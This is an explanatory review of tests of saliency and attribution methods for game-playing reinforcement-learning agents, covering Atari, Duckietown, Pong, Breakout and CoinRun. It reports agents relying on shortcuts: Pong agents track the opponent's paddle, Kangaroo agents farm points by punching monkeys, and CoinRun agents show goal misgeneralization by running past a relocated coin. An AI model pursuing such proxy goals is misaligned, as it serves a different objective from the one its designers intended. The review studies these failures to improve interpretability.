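If an agent's goal is reward, perhaps an explanation should preserve the reward rather than the action. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that most attribution methods for agents rest on "action matching", which looks for the features that keep the action the same. They object with two examples. In the first, a car that steers left by 0.12 and one that steers left by 0.15 both avoid an oncoming vehicle and earn the same reward, so features that account for the last 0.03 would be a distraction. In the second, an agent may move right to catch one ball or to dodge another, and action matching gives the same explanation for both because the action is the same.

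The RL-in-RL method trains a second network to draw a mask over the screen. The original policy acts once on the full screen and once on the masked one. A good mask highlights few pixels and leads to the same reward in both cases. Because no gradient runs through the game's reward, the mask network learns by trial and error, using PPO. Most of the experiments compare rewards over a single step, but one variant compares them over several.

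They first let policies play three Atari games while seeing only what a mask let through:

| Mask | Enduro | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward matching (RL-in-RL) | 2,802 | 2,561 | 738 |
| Action matching, learned mask | 2,755 | 2,357 | 740 |
| Perturbation method | 1,741 | 1,830 | 563 |
| Gradient method | 820 | 836 | 298 |

The learned masks did much better than the other two, but it made little difference whether they matched rewards or actions. Atari rewards are also a weak signal for a single step, because most frames give no reward no matter what the agent does. On those frames, a mask that hid everything would match the reward perfectly.

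The more informative experiments use Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards the agent for speed and for staying on the right side of the lane. Action matching highlighted all three lines on the road, the yellow one in the middle and the white ones on either side. RL-in-RL highlighted the right line, and highlighted the left one only when no other line was in view. Yang and colleagues then erased the lines one at a time and let the policy drive. Its return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line, and fell sharply without the right line. They conclude that the yellow line was "redundant attention".

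That is convincing for the return, but it is less clear that action matching was wrong. When Yang and colleagues added two more yellow lines to the road, the actions on masked and full screens agreed more closely, and when they removed the yellow line, the actions agreed less. This suggests that the line does influence the steering, but without lowering the return. If so, an attribution that marks the line as important is faithful to the policy.

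Yang and colleagues make an even weaker argument based on a new policy they trained on roads without a yellow line. Action matching highlighted the yellow line for that policy too, which they take as proof of a false attribution, since the policy could not have learned to use the line. But a network can react to things that were absent from its training, because training did not constrain its reaction to them. Comparing the policy's steering on the same road with and without the yellow line would have shown whether it reacted to the line.

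The general reply to the reward-matching argument is that return depends on the environment as well as the policy. In the example with the balls, changing only which ball earns points would change the explanation, even though the trained network would compute exactly what it did before. Beechey and colleagues treat behaviour and outcomes separately for this reason. How much a change in behaviour affects return also depends on the environment. In Duckietown, the yellow line affected behaviour but had little effect on return, while in Hopper small errors led to falls.

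*IMPACT-VLA* measured absorption by replacing an input early in a robot's task and checking whether a later input made up for the loss. Among pairs of inputs that seemed to overlap in function, the later input helped rescue the task in 81% of cases. In 62.5% of cases it did so without bringing the arm back towards its original path. A test based on success alone would have recorded little harm, although replacing the early input had plainly changed what the robot did.

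*BXRL* (2026) adds that attributions of return measure how valuable a feature is for making good decisions, so a feature can score zero even if it plays a large part in how the environment works. It proposes replacing the return in the Shapley calculation with a measure of whatever behaviour the researcher wants explained. For a lander, that could be how often it touches down at a tilt, which is closer to what an engineer might ask about than the total reward or tiny changes in a throttle command.

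Yang and colleagues would still keep action matching, since they accept that its features help people predict what an agent will do next. They describe the features from reward matching as more like a "safety boundary", the things an agent must see to keep performing as expected.

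## Changing the game: Breakout, Amidar and Pong

Masking changes the pixels a network receives, but claims about an agent are usually about objects in the game. To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues changed the game's state (the stored positions and movements of its objects) and then had the game draw the new screen. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a program can set each object directly.

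The claim that a Breakout agent aims at gaps in the wall applies to gaps anywhere in the wall. Blurring one gap can show that its pixels affect the agent's output, but testing the claim requires walls with gaps in other places. Mirroring the wall, for example, changes the game's state but keeps a gap in it. Some changes of state alter more than the researcher intended. Moving the player also changes its distance to every enemy, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention.

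Some screens that the game can draw could not have appeared in the agent's training. For instance, a program can make the displayed score count down, although scores in the real game only go up. Such a change can take the network's input as far from the training data as masking does.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating any claim based on a saliency map in a fixed form:

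$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ which leads to } B$$

Here $X$ is a set of things in the game, $R$ is an internal representation and $B$ is a behaviour. For Breakout, the claim might be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which leads it to steer the ball towards it. Each part of this claim suggests an experiment, such as moving the tunnel to see whether the saliency map follows it, or whether the agent steers the ball to its new position.

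Few published claims had been tested this way. The survey started with 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly have been tested, such as the claim that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. The sample is skewed because 17 of the 46 claims come from a 2018 paper by Zhao Yang and co-authors, but the other ten papers also rarely tested their claims.

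The three exceptions show that a test can take little effort. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right next to it. The agent passed the pellet without eating it. They also turned a formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and their agent for that game kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the formation. Rupprecht and co-authors suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. They watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

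### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Breakout players often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and breaks bricks from above. One of the best-known explanations of a game-playing network is that it learns to aim at these tunnels. Saliency maps seem to support this explanation because they often highlight the tunnel.

Atrey and colleagues started with a frame in which an A2C agent's saliency map strongly highlighted a tunnel. They mirrored the bricks, then mirrored the ball and paddle too, and separately slid the bricks sideways by different amounts. They reasoned that if the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, the highlight should move with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

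This refutes the claim that the tunnel was salient just because it was a tunnel. The network's output may still have depended on the pixels around the original tunnel, as the map indicated. The experiment also does not show whether the agent aims at tunnels, because it measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

The reasoning assumes that a network which has learned a concept will show the same saliency wherever the object is. But these agents can treat positions differently, because although their first layers apply the same filters across the whole screen, their later, fully connected layers have separate weights for each location. If most tunnels in training appeared on one side, the network may respond to a gap there and ignore the same gap elsewhere. In that case, a map that highlights only one of the two gaps is faithful, and the mistake is the human interpretation that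 the agent has learned about tunnels in general.

The assumption can also fail when the agent has learned the concept perfectly. Suppose a policy's output is the point it aims at, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. It always aims at the tunnel if there is one, and at 0.2 if there isn't. Hiding the tunnel moves its aim back to 0.2. Under the formula of Greydanus and colleagues, which takes half the squared change in output, the saliency of a tunnel at 0.6 is

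$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 0.2)^2 = 0.08$$

and that of its mirror image at −0.6 is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.6 - 0.2)^2 = 0.32$$

The tunnel on the left is four times as salient, although the policy follows the same rule on both sides. The saliency score depends on what the agent would do without the tunnel, which may differ between the two sides. Changes in saliency are therefore weak evidence for or against claims about the agent's concepts. Recording the agent's actions with the tunnel in different places would be a better test.

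### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, which is similar to Pac-Man, the player has to walk along every passage on the board while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps for an A2C agent often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues considered that the agent might use the score to guide its route. Because the game is deterministic, an agent could use the score to track how far along a memorised path it is.

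They changed the display in four ways, each with 50 samples of the first 1,000 time steps:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down by 1 to 20 at every step

The agent earned less reward under all four changes, by varying amounts, usually because it died early. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. The next table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency. "Object saliency" masks a whole object and records the change in output.

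| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Jacobian saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated resets | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random numbers | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed number | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper's text describes the correlations for object saliency as insignificant in all but one case, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This discrepancy matters little because the correlations are weak, and the p-values match a calculation that treats 1,000 successive time steps as independent, which exaggerates the evidence. Some of the correlation may also be artificial, because after an agent died, the analysis set its saliency to zero and kept its last reward.

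Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, but their result also partly supports the maps. The maps marked the score, which one might not expect to matter, and changing the score made the agent perform worse. Few published saliency maps have been confirmed in this way to mark an input the agent depends on.

The experiment refutes a stronger interpretation, that higher saliency on the score means a changed score will do more harm. There was little reason to expect this, because object saliency measures how far the output moves when the score is hidden. Hiding a wrong score may move the output as far as hiding the right one, even though only the wrong score sends the agent into an enemy.

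The agent may still be using the score to guide its route, but this is unproven, since strange numbers might simply have disrupted the network. If it is, then with the display stuck at 50, it should tend to make the moves it normally makes when its score is 50. Comparing its moves would test this better than comparing its total reward.

### Enemy distance in Amidar

From the saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues thought that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. A natural explanation is that the agent has learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. The researchers first checked whether the pattern held in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies nearer to the player or farther away. A negative correlation between salience and distance means that nearer enemies were more salient.

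| Enemy | Object saliency, ordinary play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Perturbation saliency, ordinary play | Perturbation saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 is probably a misprint for about −0.03, because its p-value of 0.35 fits only the smaller number. Object saliency then has a clear link in the expected direction for only one of the five enemies.

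The paper also reports no correlation for perturbation saliency, but its figures for ordinary play show a modest correlation for all five enemies. The impression from watching the maps therefore had some basis, at least with this method. The correlation mostly disappeared when the enemies were moved on purpose, which suggests that something else, such as the part of the board where close encounters tend to happen, made nearby enemies salient.

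The experiment is therefore good evidence against distance as the cause of the saliency, but it did not measure whether the agent avoids enemies. An agent could stay safe by following a memorised route, or it could react to enemies on its own passage and ignore closer ones on another. The distance measure adds the horizontal and vertical gaps, so it does not distinguish enemies on the agent's passage from those on another.

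Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's behavior and form hypotheses about it, and using experiments to explain it. They expect their method to work poorly when the game is changed repeatedly and the agent has recurrent memory, because the agent would carry over information from before each change.

### The opponent in Pong

People can miss an agent's reliance on the wrong object even when the map marks that object. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports such a case in Pong, found while building agents called SCoBots, which work in readable steps. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses an action with a decision tree.

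The tree for Pong was surprising because, in the example they traced, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and compared the heights of the ball and the opponent in every tenth frame. The Pearson correlation was 99.6% and the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 99.5%. The ball also flickers on screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide. The two positions are correlated, like the barometer and echo sounder readings discussed earlier, but here the correlation comes from the rules of a real game.

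Importance maps for ordinary deep networks gave no sign of this problem. For both PPO agents and deep Q-networks, the maps marked the ball and both paddles, as a person would hope. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, both the deep agents and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random play. In ordinary Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the deep PPO agents had averaged 16.4 and the SCoBots 17.2, while a random player gets −20.7.

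A different alteration keeps the opponent visible but stops it from moving after it has returned the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe how this works. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, a program overwrites the opponent's height in the console's memory with its previous value. They tested six kinds of agent, all trained on the normal game:

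| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent motionless while the ball approaches |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The first four are versions of the deep Q-network, and the last two are actor-critic agents. IMPALA's scores in the two games are within each other's margin of error, so an actor-critic agent does not necessarily depend on the opponent's movements. IMPALA was also a weaker player than PPO to begin with.

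The SCoBots were easy to repair. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play against the invisible opponent. They compare the original fault to one in CoinRun, a platform game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

### Whether the Pong maps were wrong

Delfosse and colleagues think their results give strong reason to doubt that importance maps are faithful. Blüml and colleagues likewise object that such maps lead viewers to believe the agent attends to all the relevant objects, when it uses the opponent to estimate the ball's height.

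Yet the maps did mark the opponent, and the agents did depend on it. The maps did not show how much the agents relied on each object, so a viewer who saw three highlighted objects could not tell whether the opponent was a minor influence or the main one.

The drop in score doesn't settle this either. Suppose an agent aims its paddle at a weighted average of two heights:

$$\text{aim} = w \times \text{opponent} + (1 - w) \times \text{ball}$$

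In ordinary play the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height, so every value of $w$ works about equally well. If the opponent freezes at the middle of the screen and the ball arrives 60 pixels above it, the centre of the agent's paddle is $60w$ pixels too low. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it reaches 8 pixels either way from its centre. If we ignore the size of the ball, the agent misses whenever $w$ is above 0.13.

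An agent that relies on the ball for 80% of its aim and one that relies on it for 10% would thus both miss this shot. The collapse in score shows that the agents relied on the opponent too much to cope without it, but they may still have relied mainly on the ball. A numerical attribution could in principle distinguish the 80% agent from the 10% agent, because the gradient for the opponent would be 0.2 in the first and 0.9 in the second. A heatmap would highlight the ball and the opponent for both agents.

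One could also object that the agents had never seen a Pong screen with one paddle missing, so even a network that tracked the ball properly might have broken down in the hidden-opponent test. The test with the motionless opponent addresses this because every object is present in its usual shape and colour. Most agents collapsed there too, so the missing paddle cannot be the whole explanation.

Some doubt remains because the heights of the ball and the opponent correlate at 99.6%, so a ball at the top of the screen with the opponent at the bottom is also rare. Recording where the agent's paddle goes would help. If the agent follows the opponent, its paddle should stop near the opponent's frozen height, while mere confusion would produce no such pattern. The repaired SCoBots can't resolve the question because they are new agents, but they do establish that the game is winnable with an invisible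 opponent.

In their 2017 study, Greydanus and colleagues inferred from saliency maps that their Pong agent had overfitted to its particular opponent. Atrey and colleagues listed this among the claims without experimental support. Experiments with a motionless opponent have since provided some support, although they tested other agents. An untested interpretation of a saliency map can therefore turn out to be a good hypothesis.

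### More altered Atari games

The motionless opponent is one of a larger collection of game variations. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games, and by 2025 the collection had grown to 224 variations on 33 games. Blüml and colleagues concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. This addresses the objection that agents in earlier tests might have failed simply because the new version was harder.

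To check the difficulty, they recruited about 130 people for 15 of the games. Each person practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and the altered version for 15 more. People improved in 13 games, including Pong. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The agents had no extra practice either, and most of them did much worse in most of the altered games. Some of the results were:

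| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | All bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields 1 pixel to the right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Space Invaders | Shields 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
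| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts and choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. That explanation fits Pong, but the failures in the table probably have several causes. In Breakout, an agent should look at the ball and the paddle. If it fails when they turn red, it probably no longer recognises them, and an attribution that marked the ball in the original game could have been correct.

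In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points. Agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. Removing the monkeys takes away their source of points, and their score drops to zero. The drop shows what the agents were pursuing, which feature attributions for single actions are not designed to show.

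Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels, which is only about a pixel and a half in the shrunken image that a network receives, reduced the deep Q-network's score by almost 90%. A network this sensitive to position may well respond differently to two identical Breakout tunnels in different places, and a faithful map would have to reflect this. The PPO agents' scores hardly changed beyond the margin of error, so the sensitivity varies between agents.

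SCoBots and other agents that receive lists of objects coped well with new colours, as expected, since they do not rely on raw pixels. Most changes to the rules or movements still caused large drops in their performance. Of these agents, SCoBots lost the least, with drops under 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

### Saliency tracked through training

Altering a game can test an attribution method only if the saliency map and the alteration concern the same object in the same agent, and the map should predict the result. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this than the other studies. Its authors turned saliency maps into one number per object and tracked these numbers through training. They call the numbers "attention", although the networks have no attention mechanism.

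Their main saliency method is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it. The profile for an agent then takes four steps:

1. Collect 50 game inputs in which every object is visible and none overlap, and label the pixels of each object.
2. Trace the output back to the last hidden layer and keep the units that together account for 90% of it.
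3. Trace each of those units back to the pixels and add up the scores within each object.
4. Combine the results and average over the inputs:

$$H(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k} R_k(x)\,R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $R_k(x)$ is the share of the output that comes from hidden unit $k$, $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ is the part of that unit's activity that comes from object $o$, and $N$ is the number of inputs. Suppose two hidden units account for 70% and 30% of the output. The ball supplies 60% of the first unit's activity and 10% of the second's, and the opponent supplies the rest. The ball's share is then $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$, and the opponent's is 0.55. The Pong heatmaps did not give each object's share.

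The 50 inputs stay the same throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from the network's weights. An edge detector doesn't use those weights, so its profile would be flat.

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN. In Breakout, all of them at first shifted from the bricks and the score display towards the ball and paddle, before their scores rose noticeably. Later, the bricks' share climbed to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached final scores of about 400, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed how QR-DQN differed from the other two.

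They then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO were hardly affected. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, and none of the algorithms did worse. The algorithms with the higher share for the bricks were thus the ones that did badly when the bricks changed colour, and the control shows that DQN does not react badly to every change of colour. Gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation saliency also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks.

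The store of past experience that these two algorithms learn from seems to be part of the cause. With larger stores, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller stores had a lower share and coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN. This result comes from three agents per setting.

The Breakout result may depend on details of the agents or the colours. In the tests by Blüml and colleagues, turning all the bricks red did not hurt the DQN agent, whose score rose from 123 to 144. The two studies used different DQN agents, and the new colours may have differed in brightness once the program converted the screen to greyscale. The link between the profile and robustness also rests on few independent cases, with two algorithms that failed and two that didn't.

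A second experiment used a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant only the first ball affected the reward, while in another the agent also earned a point each time it hit the second ball. Agents gave a larger share to the first ball in the first variant and to the second ball in the second. Beylier and colleagues tested 20 agents from each variant in 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, and the agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share. Swapping the colours of the balls made no difference. Agents in the first variant still gave some share to the worthless ball and sometimes went after it.

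The opponent in this custom game also copies the height of the first ball, so agents could use the same shortcut as in the Atari version. The opponent's share rose during training before the share of the agent's own paddle did. But the behavioural test only examined how agents chose between the balls, so it cannot show whether they were following the opponent.

A third experiment used a simulated arm with muscles, which had to press one of four buttons depending on the colour shown on a screen. PPO agents gave more weight to the sense of their own joints and muscles than to vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned where the buttons were and no longer needed to look at them. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres, and these agents gave significantly more weight to the buttons in the image. The new agents were also very poor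 at the task, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the two groups differ in skill as well as in their need for vision. Repeating the analysis with plain gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive. Shifting the buttons for the original agents would have been a more direct test of what those agents relied on.

The profiles are safer for comparing the same object across agents or over time than for comparing different objects in one agent, because larger objects tend to get larger shares. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their custom Pong, its share rose even in untrained networks. The bricks in Breakout cover far more of the screen than the ball, so a 60% share for the bricks does not mean that they matter more to the agent.

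Another limitation is specific to actor-critic agents. In the A2C and PPO networks for the Atari games, the policy and the critic share all their hidden layers. The checks with gradients and perturbations measured changes in the last hidden layer, not in the probability of an action. An object could therefore get a large share because it helps the critic predict the return, as the remaining bricks would, even if it doesn't affect where the paddle moves.

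Beylier and colleagues also acknowledge that someone has to define the objects in advance, and that relations such as distances and speeds are hard to label. The shortcut in Pong is such a relation, the vertical distance between the paddles. A profile could show the opponent's share of the total, but not whether the agent uses the opponent's height to find the ball or watches the opponent for another reason, such as to aim its own shot. Comparing the opponent's share in several agents with how much worse each one plays against a motionless opponent would test whether the share predicts reliance on the shortcut.

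## Inside one network: CoinRun

Most of the tests so far altered a trained network's input or the game it plays, but Jacob Hilton and colleagues (2020) also altered the network itself. They used attribution to find object detectors inside an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun, then removed some of them and watched how the agent failed. A year later, another team moved the coin in the same game, and the agent ran past it even though the coin had received positive attribution scores.

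*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters, buzzsaws and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and collecting the coin earns the only reward. A program generates each level at random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising routes.

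Hilton and colleagues trained their agent with PPO for about 2 billion time steps. At each step, the agent receives one 64 by 64 pixel image, with two small squares in the corner whose shade indicates the character's velocity. It has no memory. The network has five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, followed by outputs for one value and nine action logits, so the policy and the critic share every hidden layer. Because the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the value output is effectively an estimated probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

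### From hidden activity to object detectors

Integrated gradients normally divides an output among the pixels. Hilton and colleagues divided the value among the units of a hidden layer instead. If $A(x)$ is the activity of that layer for the observation $x$, and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value output, then $V(x) = F(A(x))$ and the scores are

$$\phi(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

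where $\odot$ multiplies the two sides entry by entry. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on an observation and record the activity of the third convolutional layer. The layer has 32 channels, each a grid that covers the screen.
2. Scale the recorded activity to 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, compute the gradient of the value at each of these ten points, and average the gradients.
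3. Multiply each average gradient by the recorded activity, which gives a score for every channel at every position.
4. Repeat this for a few thousand observations and group the channels by non-negative matrix factorisation.
5. Collect the image patches to which each group responds most strongly, and name the group after what they have in common.

The scores add up to $V(x) - F(0)$. The baseline is a layer with every activation set to zero, a state that an ordinary screen of floors and walls is unlikely to produce. Hilton and colleagues defend the choice by noting that $F(0)$ is of the same order of magnitude as the agent's average value.

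Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two smaller, non-negative ones, $M \approx WH$. Each row of $M$ is one position in one observation, and each column is a channel. Each row of $H$ is a mixture of channels, called a direction, and $W$ gives the amount of each direction at each position. Attributions can be negative, so Hilton and colleagues put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Their four directions detected buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and either the agent or enemies moving right. Each direction consisted almost entirely of a single channel, so the factorisation mainly selected the channels that mattered most to the value.

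Earlier papers had already attributed outputs to hidden units. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) defined the conductance of a hidden unit as the share of integrated gradients that flows through it as the input changes from a baseline image to the actual one. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that conductance equals integrated gradients on the hidden layer if the path follows the hidden activity that the intermediate images produce. Hilton and colleagues instead used a straight line through the hidden activity, which can divide the credit differently. Suppose the output is $h_1 h_2$, and the hidden units depend on a single input $x$ as $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, conductance gives the units 1/3 and 2/3, while the straight line gives each 1/2. The straight line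 needs no baseline image, but it passes through combinations of activity that may not correspond to any image.

When the output is a sum of contributions from the network's parts, the gradient is the same along the whole path, so one point is enough. *Decision transformer interpretability*, a study of a transformer-based agent, describes its attributions for action logits as a single-step version of Hilton and colleagues' method.

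Researchers can check scores for hidden units by switching the units off. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this on an image classifier, for the ten filters with the highest scores in each of 100 photographs. The correlation between a filter's conductance and the resulting drop in the class score was 0.79. On average, removing 3.7 filters was enough to change the classification. The CoinRun study applied a similar check to an agent, using complete games instead of single outputs.

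### Removing the buzzsaw detector

To make the agent blind to a feature with direction $v$, Hilton and colleagues multiplied the weights of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

This matrix removes the part of the activity that lies along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Since each direction was nearly a single channel, the edit came close to deleting the weights that read this channel. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted the levels it failed, by the object that caused the failure:

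| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the buzzsaw direction, the agent ran into buzzsaws more than thirty times as often, but its other failures did not increase. General damage to the network would have made the agent worse at avoiding enemies too. The second edit was a little less precise. It also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies in CoinRun can turn round.

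This is stronger evidence than most masking tests provide, because the test left the screen unaltered and measured behaviour over whole levels. It also shows that the policy uses the buzzsaw feature, although the feature was found through attributions for the critic's value. The policy and critic share their hidden layers, which made this possible but did not guarantee it.

The last row of the table shows that the network does not rely on the detector alone to avoid buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by about 32 percentage points, while the edit raised them by about 12, or 39% as much. Hilton and colleagues tried repeating the edit but could not get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which their attributions had not identified.

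The edits are also stronger evidence for the detectors than for the attribution scores. Any method that picked the same channel would have passed, regardless of the size or sign of the score it gave the buzzsaw in a particular frame. Both edits removed hazards, so the coin detector, which was later disputed, was not tested this way.

### Mixed signs and outlier frames

The scores usually had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies. But in one frame, the buzzsaw channel had a positive score at one position and a negative score right next to it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that the cause is collinearity, the same effect that earlier gave two identical height sensors scores of +1.8 and −1.2. Their example is the end of a level, where a coin and a long wall always appear together. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for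 each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and training would not favour either option.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that it is notoriously hard to tell whether a model is behaving strangely or an attribution method is working badly, and studying a single trained agent doesn't help much. Retraining from several random starts would help, because accidental signs should vary between the resulting networks.

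Attributions were even stranger when the network made a mistake. In one frame, the value fell from 94% to 85% for a single time step because the network mistook the crouching character, grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Hilton and colleagues found the error because the attributions pointed to the character. However, most of the other features also had large positive and negative scores in that frame, and the researchers had no good explanation for them. In such frames, a large part of the attribution also often fell outside all the directions they had extracted, perhaps partly because they computed the directions from thousands of equally weighted frames, so rare frames had little influence.

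This matters for anyone who uses attribution to investigate failures, since failures tend to occur in unusual frames.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues also ran Hilton and colleagues' published model in the altered levels, and it behaved the same way.

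*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication, and *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports another, with success rates. The trained agent in the 2023 paper got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that picked at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could easily explain the small difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

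Langosco and colleagues used a better comparison, which was how often an agent would run into the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would. So the coin probably influenced the policy slightly, but much less than one would expect if the agent were trying to reach it.

These results appear to conflict with the attributions, because the coin had scored positively in ordinary levels. The team therefore applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to the altered levels and found that the coin generally no longer scored positively there. One feature clearly detected coins in ordinary levels, while several features responded to coins in the altered levels, some of which also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground.

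Langosco and colleagues compared the average value their own agents' critic assigned to 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also drew gradient maps for the critic, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The signs made little sense (buzzsaws sometimes had positive scores), so they looked only at the magnitudes. They acknowledge that the maps alone left open whether the coin was also somewhat important, a question the image comparison answered more clearly.

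### Hilton's objections to the comparison

Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out several problems with the attributions for the altered levels.

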